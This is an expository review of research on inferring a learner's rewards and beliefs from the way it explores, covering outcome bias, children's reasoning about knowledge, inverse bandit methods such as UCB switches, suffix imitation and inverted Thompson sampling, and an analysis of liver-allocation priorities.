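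Researchers have found similar effects outside the laboratory. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) uses injuries to opposing players as a measure of luck in European football and finds that luck affected whether clubs dismissed their managers. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which experienced pilots rated decisions in simulated flights lower when the outcomes were bad.

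Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn very little from it. The coaches were learners judging their own choices. A learner who overreacts to luck in this way will switch too often, and an observer may think she has discovered something about her options when she has only been unlucky.

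### Do the findings conflict?

Young children understand a distinction that university students ignore, but the two groups had different information. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the observer does not know what the decision-maker knew. The children in the second fruit experiment lacked this knowledge.

We can apply the figures from the earlier example of Sally's snacks, in which an experienced chooser picks what she likes 90 per cent of the time and a naive one 60 per cent. If one puppet is naive and only one of them says "Yuck!", the odds that it was the naive one are

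$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6$$

The children were therefore right to use the result. Baron and Hershey's students, however, already knew everything the physician knew, including the odds of success, so the patient's death gave them no further reason to criticise the decision.

The two findings are therefore consistent, and they may have the same cause. Baron and Hershey suggest that adults learn the useful rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, then apply it in cases where it does not hold. A child who followed the same rule would do well in the second fruit experiment without thinking about expected reward. The third and fourth experiments are better evidence that children do think about it, because the children did not know whether either puppet was pleased with her fruit.

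For a more direct comparison, researchers could tell children exactly what each puppet knew, give the puppets different luck, and ask which one had chosen well. Baron and Hershey mention earlier studies of how outcomes affect children's moral judgements, but the children in those studies judged blame or punishment, which can reasonably depend on the harm done. In most of the studies, the children also weren't told everything that the person in the story knew.

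People who look at a learner's rewards to understand her better may also use them to judge her reasoning, a tendency called outcome bias. A run of bad luck would then make a good learner look foolish.

Some recent studies suggest that children can take luck into account. In *Who Peeked?* (2024), children judged whether someone had known which gumballs they were picking or had been lucky. The children considered the proportions of gumballs and the order in which the person picked them. The paper cautions that the task did not necessarily require the children to think about knowledge itself.

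Surprise is another possible clue, because it shows that someone expected a different result. *When Success Is Surprising* (2025) reports that children aged six to eight could infer a person's competence from other people's surprise when that person succeeded or failed. Four- and five-year-olds could not, although earlier studies found that even infants can use surprise to learn about physical objects.

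### What exploring shows about the explorer

Whether a learner chooses to look for information can also show what she already knows. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2018), in *Success does not imply knowledge*, found that preschoolers credit someone with prior knowledge if she correctly says what is in a container without looking, but not if she looks first.

A person may also decide not to look because it takes too much effort. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, in *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (2021), tested whether four- and five-year-olds take this into account. They introduced a strong puppet, who could lift boxes easily, and a weak one, who struggled. The experimenter told each puppet that there was something special under a box and offered a chance to lift it. Both declined. When asked which puppet already knew what was there, 36 of 48 children chose the strong one. The weak puppet might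 have been avoiding the effort, but the strong puppet could have looked with almost no effort.

In a second experiment, both puppets lifted the box, and 32 of 48 children said that the weak one had really wanted to know what was under it. Children sometimes assume that strong people are also knowledgeable, but control experiments in which the puppets never had the chance to lift the second box suggested that this assumption did not explain the first result.

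An observer who knows how much money or effort a learner would spend on exploring can reason about how much she expected to gain from it. If a diner passes over a new dish that costs no more than her usual one, she may already know that she dislikes it. If the new dish costs three times as much, the observer can infer less from her choice about what she knows.

But the same paper lists many mistakes that preschoolers make about knowledge. They do not recognise that someone who does not know which of two boxes holds an object will search at random, and they attribute expertise to people who confidently answer questions nobody could answer. A child can therefore understand why someone would look for information and still predict poorly what an ignorant person will do.

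Adults also use this reasoning to decide when to watch other people and when to explore for themselves. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) compared people's choices with several computer models in games where watching and exploring both had a cost. The best model inferred the other player's goals and beliefs, and weighed the cost of watching against that of exploring. In the first experiment, with one expert whose goal was known, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with how much people watched. The correlation was 0.91 when the expert might have had any of three goals.

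A model that inferred goals and beliefs but ignored the costs watched too much. Models that did not reason about the other player matched people's choices poorly, especially in the more complicated games. These results show that people can judge when another person's actions are worth watching. But in both experiments they watched an expert, whose actions are a better guide than a learner's.

### Watching a machine learn

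In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a computer program using reinforcement learning to cross an icy grid without falling into holes. The videos followed the program from its first attempts to its last, and the viewers described what they thought was happening. The researchers sorted their comments into four main themes: what the program wanted, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

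Some viewers made claims that the evidence didn't support. One thought the program was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Others described careful strategies, and Hilpert and colleagues suggest that viewers may have seen more deliberate planning than there was. The animated character's human appearance and the researchers' questions about its "brain" may have encouraged such descriptions.

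In a second study, the researchers replaced the character with two robots. One cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Thirty-four people watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of learning. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the other faster later. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge, or was trying to learn about its surroundings, had almost disappeared by the last clips.

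The study shows that people can recognise learning from behaviour alone, at least when the task is clear. It provides much less evidence about whether they can work out what a learner wants, because the researchers explained the robots' objectives and rewards before the videos began. A viewer who didn't know that the robot should avoid the vases might think that breaking one was its goal rather than a mistake.

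## Recovering true rewards from an agent's exploration

The people who watched the robots knew the rewards in advance. An observer who does not know them has to infer them from how the agent learns, and the agent's mistakes can help. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine an agent's rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that this is possible in a bandit problem if the observer knows the agent's learning rule and watches for long enough.

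In the inverse bandit problem, an observer has to estimate every option's true value from the agent's choices alone. Choices can reveal only the differences between those values, so Guo and colleagues tell the observer the true value of the best option, but not which option it is. Without that value, the observer can still estimate the differences.

An observer cannot recover the options' true rewards by watching an expert who always chooses the best one. Suppose option A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the expert chooses it every day. She would do the same whether option B succeeded 79 per cent of the time or never, so her choices show only that B is worse. A learner would soon give up on B if it never worked, but might still be testing it after thousands of rounds if it were almost as good as A. An observer can therefore estimate how much worse B is from how often the learner tries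 it.

Some learners' choices do not reveal the size of the gap between the options' true rewards. A learner with $T = 10{,}000$ rounds could choose at random for the first 464 (about $T^{2/3}$) and then stay with whichever option had the better average. This explore-then-commit rule is a no-regret rule if the random phase grows as $T^{2/3}$. But she tries B about 232 times in the random phase whatever its true value is, so her choices show which option had the better average but not by how much. To estimate the gap, the observer needs a learner whose results affect how long she explores.

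### A limit on every method

Even with a suitable learner, the observer's accuracy depends on how much she explores. Guo and colleagues prove this for options that pay 0 or 1 and have true values between 0.25 and 0.75. Take any such bandit and any inferior option $a$ in it, and write $E[N_a(T)]$ for the number of times the learner can expect to choose $a$. There is always a second bandit, differing only in the value of $a$, such that in at least one of the two the observer's expected error about $a$ is at least

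$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{E[N_a(T)]}}\right)$$

To see why, suppose two restaurants are identical except that the dumplings are slightly better in one. If the difference is small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$, then $n$ plates of dumplings will give much the same results in both. The diner will make much the same choices, and the observer will be unable to tell which restaurant she is in. Any estimate he makes of the dumplings' value will therefore be off by at least half the difference in one of the restaurants.

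The limit holds even if the observer sees the rewards, because it comes from the bandit problem itself, where the agent can learn about dumplings only by eating them.

With 100 expected tries the bound is only 1/160, or about 0.006, which is not very demanding. The square root matters more, because halving the bound takes four times as many tries. Lai and Robbins showed that the best learners try an inferior option a number of times that grows only like the logarithm of $T$. A learner who has made 10,000 choices would therefore have to make $10^{16}$ in total to quadruple that number.

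A learner who explores less therefore earns more reward but gives the observer less information. With two options, her expected regret $R$ is the gap $\Delta$ multiplied by the expected number of times she chooses the worse one, so the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/R}$.

### Reading the gap from a switch

A UCB learner chooses the option with the highest total of average reward and uncertainty bonus. In the usual version, the bonus for an option that she has tried $n$ times is

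$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

With $T = 10{,}000$, the bonus is about $4.29/\sqrt{n}$. The observer cannot see her averages, but he can count her tries and so calculate every bonus.

Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for her average rewards from A and B, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ for the number of times she has tried each. If she chooses B, its total must be at least as high as A's:

$$m_B + C(N_B) \ge m_A + C(N_A)$$

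If she goes back to A in the next round, A's total must now be at least as high as B's. Only B's total has changed in the meantime, and one more try changes it very little. The two totals must therefore be almost equal, which gives

$$m_A - m_B \approx C(N_B) - C(N_A)$$

The left side is the learner's estimated gap, which the observer cannot see, but he can calculate the right side from the counts. After many tries, her averages are close to the true values, so the right side also estimates the true gap. The observer uses the last switch of this kind, when she has the most experience.

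Suppose that in round 9,900 she tries B for the 160th time and then returns to A, which she has chosen 9,740 times. The bonuses are 0.339 for B and 0.043 for A, so the observer estimates a gap of 0.296, compared with the true gap of 0.3. The 160th try lowered B's bonus by about 0.001 and moved its average by at most 1/160, or about 0.006, so the totals differed by at most about 0.007 after it.

Different counts in the same round would have implied different gaps:

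| Tries of B by round 9,900 | Bonus for B | Bonus for A | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.679 | 0.043 | 0.64 |
| 160 | 0.339 | 0.043 | 0.30 |
| 640 | 0.170 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 2,560 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.03 |

If B's results have by chance been worse than its true average, the learner tries it less often, and the observer overestimates the gap. He could not do much better even if he saw every reward, because an average of 160 results from an option that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 0.04. Guo and colleagues prove that his expected error shrinks at the rate in the lower bound, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. With two options, their proof requires a history of about 6,200 rounds for a gap of 0.3 and about 72,000 for a gap of 0.1.

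An observer could estimate the gap $\Delta$ between an inferior option and the best one using only $N$, the total number of times the learner tries the inferior option. A good learner tries it on the order of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, so the estimate would be a constant times $\sqrt{\ln T/N}$. This would usually rank the options correctly, but the right constant varies from option to option, and the error may never shrink, however long he watches.

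The calculation is easier if the learner uses successive elimination. She tries all the remaining options in turn and permanently drops any whose average is at least $2C(n)$ below the best. When she drops an option, its gap must be close to $2C(n)$. With a gap of 0.3, this happens after about 820 tries of each option, since $2 \times 4.29/\sqrt{820} \approx 0.30$. Her regret is then about 246, compared with 48 for the UCB learner above, but the observer's estimate has a little over half the error.

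In both cases the observer has to know the learner's rule, including the size of her bonus. If her bonus were half as large as he thought, she would try B only about 45 times, and he would estimate a gap of 0.6 instead of 0.3. But this mistake multiplies every gap by the same factor, so his estimates of the ratios between gaps would still be correct. An unknown $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula causes the same difficulty.

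### How well the estimates worked

Guo and colleagues simulated UCB learners choosing between options with true values of 1 and 0.5, and varied the size of the bonus so that some learners explored more than others. Learners that explored more had higher regret, but the true values could be estimated more accurately from their behaviour. As the theory predicts, plotting the mean squared error of the estimates against regret put the results for different bonuses on the same line, with twice the regret giving about half the squared error.

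In another simulation, the four options had true values of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The worst option's value was the hardest to estimate because the learner gave up on it soonest. An observer can therefore tell that she dislikes it, but can estimate how much less precisely than for the other options.

The researchers also used data on battery-charging protocols. Each protocol was an option, and its reward was the battery's lifetime. A simulated UCB learner searched for the best of 20 protocols, and the estimates of their lifetimes improved as the search went on. In a similar test on genes that affect how influenza replicates, the error was about the same with 100, 200 or 400 genes to choose from.

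In these cases an observer might know the rule, because someone programmed it. But whoever ran the experiment would normally have recorded the results, so it is not clear how often anyone would need to infer them. The method would be more useful for inferring people's private rewards, but the rule people follow is usually unknown. People also choose partly at random, and the paper leaves randomised rules for future work.

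### Options that share features

A film service with thousands of films cannot test each one separately on a viewer. It can instead describe each film by a few numbers, such as how funny or violent it is, and assume that her enjoyment is a weighted sum of them:

$$\mu(a) = \theta_1 a_1 + \theta_2 a_2 + \cdots + \theta_d a_d$$

The numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_d$ describe the film and the weights $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_d$ describe the viewer's tastes. The service is now the learner and has to find the weights. It also learns about the other films from each one it shows her, so we can no longer infer how much worse a film is than the best one from the number of times the service has tried it.

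*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for a learner that uses phased elimination. In each phase, the learner tests the remaining films, estimates the weights again and drops every film whose estimated reward is below the best by more than a set margin, which halves from one phase to the next. Films dropped in the last phase are therefore only slightly worse than the best, by roughly the margin. The observer knows the best film and its reward, so he can assign a reward to each of these films and solve for the weights. He needs only one run of the learner.

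For example, suppose there are two features, and the observer estimates that two films with features (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) are each worth 0.70. Then

$$0.9\,\theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2 = 0.70, \qquad 0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.9\,\theta_2 = 0.70$$

and both weights are 0.5. If he overestimates the second film's reward by 0.02, he gets 0.48 and 0.53, which is still close. But if the second film had features (0.88, 0.52), almost the same as the first, this small error would give him weights of 0.14 and 1.14. Guha and colleagues therefore pick films that point in different directions, and their guarantee applies only if the last films to go include enough of them.

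How fast the error shrinks also depends on the set of films. In the best case, it shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and no method can beat that rate. In less favourable cases, it may shrink only as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, and the observer then needs 16 times as many rounds to halve it.

Guha and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of 25 million film ratings. They used 6,000 users' ratings of 4,000 films to derive a short list of numbers for each film and each user, and treated a user's numbers as her true weights. A simulated recommender then learned her tastes, and the observer tried to recover the weights from the recommender's choices. They repeated this for ten users, and also ran the test on Amazon's music reviews. The table shows the average size of the error as a fraction of the size of the true weights.

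| Number of features | Films: observer | Films: learner | Music: observer | Music: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

With two features, the observer's error for films was almost 80 times the learner's. With eight, his error was nearly as low as the learner's for films and lower for music, but mainly because the learner's error had grown much larger. He also had the advantage of knowing the best option's reward, which the learner did not know. Errors of 30 to 50 per cent seem too large for learning a viewer's tastes in detail, but they may be small enough for guessing which kinds of film she prefers.

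### Ignoring the early choices

These methods use exploration as evidence of the true rewards. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, instead treat exploration as noise and discard the agent's early choices.

The learner faces a contextual bandit, in which each round offers a new set of options, each described by features. In a method called suffix imitation, the observer ignores the first $T_0$ of the $N$ rounds and looks for the weights that best reproduce the learner's remaining choices, assuming that she always picks the option with the highest weighted sum of features. Ideally he would minimise the number of disagreements between the predicted and actual choices, but that is hard to compute, so in practice he fits a model with the same form as the Boltzmann formula.

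The agent's choices can show more than an expert's, which show only which option is best, because the agent's options change. For example, if a menu changes daily and a diner must often choose between a spicier dish and a cheaper one, her choices show how much extra she will pay for spice.

But the learner would make the same choices if all her weights were twice as large, so the observer cannot determine their absolute size. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and measure success by predictive regret, the average reward someone would lose in new rounds by following the recovered weights. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call the learner's utility function "entirely recoverable", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports.

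The theorem assumes that after round $T_0$ the learner picks a wrong option with probability at most $\eta$, whatever the options are, and that $\eta$ is below one half. If she is right more often than wrong in every situation, then the rule that agrees with her most often in the long run is the correct one. Wherever another rule picks a wrong option, its expected agreement with her is lower by at least $1-2\eta$. With $d$ features, at most $K$ options in a round and $L = N - T_0$ rounds left, the predictive regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

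$$\frac{c}{1-2\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{d\ln K\,\ln L + \ln(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

where $c$ is a constant.

Discarding more rounds lowers $\eta$, which improves the first factor, but also lowers $L$, which worsens the second. Suppose the observer has 10,000 rounds and considers discarding 3,981. Ignoring logarithms, the smaller sample raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000/6{,}019} \approx 1.29$. If discarding them cuts the highest error rate from 30 to 10 per cent, the first factor falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the bound improves overall. If it only cuts the rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the first factor falls from 1.25 to 1.11, and he would do better to keep every round.

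The exact cut-off matters less in a long history. If $T_0 = N^\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the share of rounds the observer discards shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The predictive regret then falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is also the usual rate for the learner's own average regret. Kong and colleagues suggest $\alpha = 0.9$, which discards 40 per cent of 10,000 rounds and 25 per cent of a million.

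They tested this on simulated learners with 50 features and 200 options in each round. As they varied the cut-off, the error was high when the observer kept everything or discarded almost everything, and lowest in between. With the best cut-off, he estimated the direction of the true weights about as accurately as the learner did. However, they found that cut-off by comparing the results with the true weights, which a real observer does not have. The $N^{0.9}$ rule did worse than the best cut-off on short histories but came close to it on long ones.

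The paper presents its assumption as a consequence of low regret, but low regret does not guarantee it. Suppose a learner chooses at random whenever the round number is a perfect square, and otherwise chooses greedily from what those random tries have taught her. The random rounds become increasingly rare, so she can be a no-regret learner. Yet with 200 options, she will almost certainly choose wrongly in each random round, however late it comes. The theorem does not cover such lapses, though they would probably do little harm in practice because the method finds the best fit over all the remaining rounds.

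An observer cannot check the assumption directly, since he does not know which choices were right. Kong and colleagues suggest checking whether the learner's choices become easier to predict. In their simulations, prediction accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points between the early rounds and the late ones. This check is useful if the observer already trusts the learner to find good options, but it would not detect a greedy learner who had settled on a bad one, because her choices would also be very easy to predict.

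### Using the whole history

An earlier method that Zhang and Shen also worked on, inverse batched contextual bandit (*IBCB*; Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), keeps the early choices. It applies to a learner that revises its estimates only after a batch of choices, as a recommender might do overnight. The observer has to know how the learner revises its estimates and calculates its bonuses.

Each choice then gives him an inequality. If a UCB learner with estimated weights $\hat\theta$ picks an option with features $x_1$ over one with features $x_2$, then

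$$\hat\theta \cdot x_1 + \text{bonus}_1 \ \ge\ \hat\theta \cdot x_2 + \text{bonus}_2$$

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. The observer can calculate the bonuses, which depend only on the options that the learner has tried. He cannot calculate $\hat\theta$, because it depends on the hidden rewards. The method replaces each hidden reward with its expected value, which is the weighted sum under the true weights. Every choice then becomes a linear constraint on those weights. Of all the weights that satisfy the constraints, the method selects the ones with the smallest sum of squares, a standard problem that existing software solves quickly.

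In a plain bandit, this is close to the earlier reasoning about switches. The UCB learner's bonuses implied that the gap was at most 0.297 when she chose B for the 160th time, and at least 0.296 when she returned to A. The earlier method uses only the last such switch, while this one uses every choice.

Replacing rewards with their expected values can cause errors, because a choice caused by bad luck produces a false constraint. By her third visit, the diner had tried each dish once, so the bonuses were equal. She ordered dumplings because her only bowl of laksa had been bad, but the method would infer that dumplings are at least as good as laksa. Large batches make such errors less likely. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the learner made 1,000 choices between revisions, so much of the luck had averaged out by the first revision.

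With a simulated UCB learner, the recovered weights led to the same choice as the learner's final rule in 85.6 per cent of new rounds. Ordinary imitation of the whole history, which treats every choice as equally good, matched it in 79.1 per cent and took about 17 times as long to compute. When the observer saw only the first half of the history, the figures fell to 77.5 and 65.6 per cent. Modelling the learning therefore helped most when much of the evidence came from choices the learner made while still inexperienced.

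The results with MovieLens data were less consistent. The method agreed with a UCB learner's final rule more often than the other methods did, but with a Thompson sampling learner its agreement was 84.4 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for an older method that assumes a fixed expert. Xu and colleagues think this happened because their method ignores the randomness in the learner's choices.

### How much of the history to keep

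Kong and colleagues do not test suffix imitation against the earlier method, so we don't know which is more accurate on the same data. But the two methods require different information and are used to answer different questions.

If the diner's friend only wants to order for her, he just needs to know that she likes laksa better, which he can learn from her settled habits. If the laksa costs more or the only place that serves it is across town, he needs to know how much better she likes it. When the same two dishes are on offer every time, he can infer this only from the times she departs from her usual choice, and he has to know the rule she follows in doing so.

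When the options vary, the learner's later choices can also show how she trades one feature against another. Suffix imitation is then the safer method for an observer who does not know her rule, provided the history is long and she has had enough feedback to correct her mistakes. This makes it attractive for studying people, whose rules we seldom know. It also suits someone who wants to copy a learner's best decisions and does not need to know her true values.

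Methods that model learning have an advantage when the history is short, because it may end before the agent's behaviour has settled. For example, a company that buys the records of a rival's first month of recommendations has no reliable later phase to imitate. It would have to work out how the rival's recommender was learning, and a wrong guess could distort every estimate. It could test its guess by recovering the reward weights from the first three weeks and using them, with the assumed learning rule, to predict the fourth.

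An observer also needs the early choices to find out what the learner believed at the time, rather than what was true. If he has only early choices and does not know her learning rule, he has to make weaker assumptions about it and accept less precise answers.

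## Recovering the learner's own estimates

After four visits, the diner's estimates wrongly favour dumplings over laksa, so if she is greedy, she will order dumplings again. The true values affect her choices only through the meals she has already eaten, and her estimates sum up those meals. An observer therefore needs her estimates to predict her next order or find out what she has got wrong. Her choices are more direct evidence of those estimates than of the true values.

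An observer's error about the true values has a lower bound because the learner rarely tries the worse options. Inferring the learner's own estimates also avoids this obstacle. She has an estimate of an option even before she tries it, and under the right conditions an observer can recover the gap between two estimates exactly.

A greedy learner picks dumplings whether her estimate for them is higher by 0.07 or by 0.7, so the observer cannot measure the gap from her choices alone. To measure it, the observer needs a learner who chooses partly at random, with probabilities that depend on how far apart her estimates are.

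### From beliefs to choice probabilities

Thompson sampling is the best-known rule of this kind. Suppose the learner's belief about option A is a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and her belief about B has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.4. The means are her value estimates, and the standard deviations measure her uncertainty. In each round she draws a value from each belief and chooses the option with the higher draw, which is B about 25 per cent of the time. Given her beliefs, this is also the probability that B is the better option.

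With two options, a simple formula connects these probabilities to the gap. With more than two, an option's chance of winning depends on all the other draws, and the observer has no simple formula to invert. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) developed a fast approximation to these probabilities in *LITE*, and Petriconi and colleagues turn it into a choice rule that an observer can invert.

Instead of comparing the draws with one another, the rule compares each option with a common bar, $\kappa$. The probability of choosing option $a$ is the chance that a draw from the learner's belief about it would clear the bar:

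$$q_a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is her value estimate, $\sigma_a$ is her uncertainty, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. She sets the bar at the one height that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example the bar is at 0.5, which gives A a probability of $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$ and B a probability of $\Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$.

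Replacing the normal curve with another smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 gives a different rule in the same family. Petriconi and colleagues also use a curve called $\Psi$, which guarantees that the learner is no-regret when her beliefs meet certain conditions. The normal curve has no such guarantee yet.

### Running the rule backwards

An observer who knows the probabilities 0.69 and 0.31, and the uncertainties 0.2 and 0.4, can recover the gap in three steps:

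1. He applies the inverse of the normal curve to each probability, which gives $z_A = 0.5$ and $z_B = -0.5$. A's estimate is half an uncertainty above the bar, and B's is half an uncertainty below it.
2. He multiplies each number by the option's uncertainty. A's estimate is 0.1 above the bar and B's is 0.2 below it.
3. He subtracts one from the other, and the unknown bar cancels out.

In symbols,

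$$\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B = z_A\sigma_A - z_B\sigma_B = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$$

As with true values, the learner's choices reveal only the gap between its estimates, not the estimates themselves. With more than two options, the observer does not know which is truly best, so he measures each gap from the option the learner chose most often.

He can work out her uncertainties without seeing any rewards. If her beliefs about the options are independent, the variance formula for detergent shoppers gives $\sigma_a^2$ from the variance of her initial belief, the variance $s^2$ of a single reward around its mean, and the number of times she has tried the option, $N_a$. If both variances are 1, her uncertainty $\sigma_a$ is 0.2 after 24 tries and about 0.4 after five.

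The observer therefore has to know both variances. Petriconi and colleagues tested what happens when he is wrong about the initial one, multiplying it by factors from a quarter to four for one option at a time. The errors were largest early on and generally faded as the learner gained experience. According to the formula, if he thinks the initial variance is 4 when it is 1, his estimate of her uncertainty about an untried option is twice the true value, but after five tries it is only 7 per cent too high. A mistake about $s$ would not fade, because after many tries her uncertainty is close to $s/\sqrt{N_a}$, so doubling $s$ for every option doubles every gap he infers.

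He also needs to assume roughly the right rule for the learner. If the learner had used exact Thompson sampling, a probability of 0.69 would have meant a gap of about 0.22, so his answer of 0.30 would be about a third too high. Petriconi and colleagues allow for such mismatches with a wider family of learners, whose choice probabilities and estimated gaps stay within set distances of what the reference rule would produce from the same history. A Thompson sampler who starts with the same beliefs as the reference learner forms the same estimates, so only her choice probabilities differ.

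### Strong preferences are hard to measure

The inverse curve becomes very steep near 0 and 1. With the same uncertainties as before, the inferred gap changes as follows:

| Probability of choosing A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 0.999 | 1.85 |
| 0.9999 | 2.23 |

Raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.38 to the gap, while the same change near 0.69 would add less than 0.002. The observer can hardly tell the two high probabilities apart, because 1,000 choices without a single B are only about two and a half times as likely at 0.9999 as at 0.999. He can therefore conclude that the gap is large, but he can't tell how large it is.

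Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only some of the rounds. They keep a round if the learner chose something other than her usual favourite and both options had a probability of at least $\gamma$, a threshold set below one half. A higher threshold makes each inferred gap more stable but leaves fewer rounds. With two options and $\gamma = 0.4$, a round counts only if A's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the example, this means a gap of no more than 0.15, so the most reliable measurements come from rounds in which she is nearly indifferent.

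Such moments become rare as she learns, so an observer can learn little from this method about how confident a settled learner is in her favourite, however long he watches.

### Estimating the probabilities

The observer sees the learner's choices but not their probabilities, and a single choice does not show whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.9. The problem is simplest when the learner revises her beliefs only after a batch of choices. Her probabilities then stay fixed within each batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often she picks each option. With four options and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, the paper's guarantee is that all 80 estimates are within about 0.064 of the true probabilities, with 95 per cent confidence.

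If the estimated probabilities are off by at most $\eta$, the error in a gap is at most $(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)\,c\,\eta$, where $c$ is the steepest slope of the inverse curve over the range in use. In the example, suppose that he accepts rounds with estimated probabilities of at least 0.3 and that $\eta = 0.05$. The slope is then at most 3.15, and his estimate of the gap is within about 0.09 of the truth. Larger batches reduce $\eta$ but make the learner wait longer before she can use what she has learned.

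A recommender that updates overnight might make 1,000 choices between revisions, but a diner will not make that many. For learners who revise after every choice, Petriconi and colleagues tried counting the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The learner's beliefs may change within that window, and the researchers offer no guarantee for this method.

Their main simulations used four options with true values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and 100 runs for each setting. As the theory predicts, larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities, and higher thresholds left fewer usable rounds. They also tried the method on Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules that do not belong exactly to the invertible family. Errors were smallest for Thompson sampling, whose probabilities are closest to those of the reference rule. In this test they gave the observer the learner's exact probabilities, so the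 results show how much error comes from assuming the wrong rule, but not how well the observer would do from choices alone.

Their overall error score averages over all rounds and counts the unusable ones as zero, so it falls when fewer rounds are usable. With eight options and $\gamma = 0.4$, the score was very small mainly because hardly any rounds were usable, and Petriconi and colleagues warn against interpreting the low score as better accuracy.

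### How priorities in liver transplantation changed

An observer who cannot estimate probabilities round by round can instead assume something about how beliefs change over time. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) do this in *Inverse Contextual Bandits* for the allocation of donated livers in the United States. They treat the people who make these decisions as one learner. Each time an organ arrives, the learner chooses a patient from the waiting list by comparing features such as age and blood test results. The learner has beliefs about the weight of each feature, which is how much it contributes to the value of a transplant.

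In each round of the model, the learner draws one set of weights from its current belief, as in Thompson sampling, and then chooses a patient by the Boltzmann formula. Hüyük and colleagues offer two ways to infer how the belief changed.

The first algorithm assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule. It starts with an initial estimate of the true weights and the learner's initial belief. It then generates many sequences of hidden rewards that would fit the observed choices, adjusts its estimate to make those sequences more probable, and repeats. This produces estimates of both the true weights and the learner's changing beliefs.

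The second approach makes no assumption about how the learner uses rewards. It treats the average weights as a random walk, so small changes from one decision to the next are more probable than large ones, and searches for paths that explain the choices. This approach is less restrictive, but it does not estimate the true weights.

They tested both on simulated learners with known beliefs. The table shows the average error, added up over the eight weights, for four of the seven kinds of learner.

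| Simulated learner | Fixed expert assumed | Five periods fitted separately | Bayesian updating assumed | Random walk assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Learns at a steady pace | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Each method did best when its assumption was close to the truth. Splitting the history into separate periods did worse than ignoring learning, because each period had too little data. The results are averages of only five runs, and the fixed-expert results varied so much that some of the differences may be due to chance.

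For the real data, they used the random-walk method on 2,500 organ arrivals, sampled from transplant records covering 1995 to 2020. Each arrival had three candidates, the patient who received the liver and two others drawn from the waiting list at the time. The results follow the history of the MELD score, which measures how severe a patient's liver disease is:

- **After 2002.** Two blood measures, creatinine and INR (which reflects how slowly blood clots), were among the least important features in 2000 but gained importance over the decade. The MELD score, which gives both a heavy weight, came into use in 2002.
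- **Late 2000s.** Both measures then lost importance. More patients were receiving priority through exceptions for conditions such as liver cancer, which their blood results did not reflect.
- **After 2015.** Both gained importance again, after officials capped the extra priority that these exceptions could give.

The algorithm had no information about these policies, so the agreement suggests that it detected real changes in practice. The agreement is weaker evidence that the doctors' beliefs changed, because a doctor who followed the new score without believing in it, or whose priorities had changed, would have made the same choices. The random-walk method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it uses neither the patients' outcomes nor a rule for learning from them.

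The choice of data raises other doubts. Hüyük and colleagues mention that waiting time was the dominant factor before MELD, but it is not one of the eight features they analysed, so the estimates for 2000 leave out what probably mattered most. Distance is also missing, and some of the candidates drawn from the waiting list may have been too far away to receive the organ.

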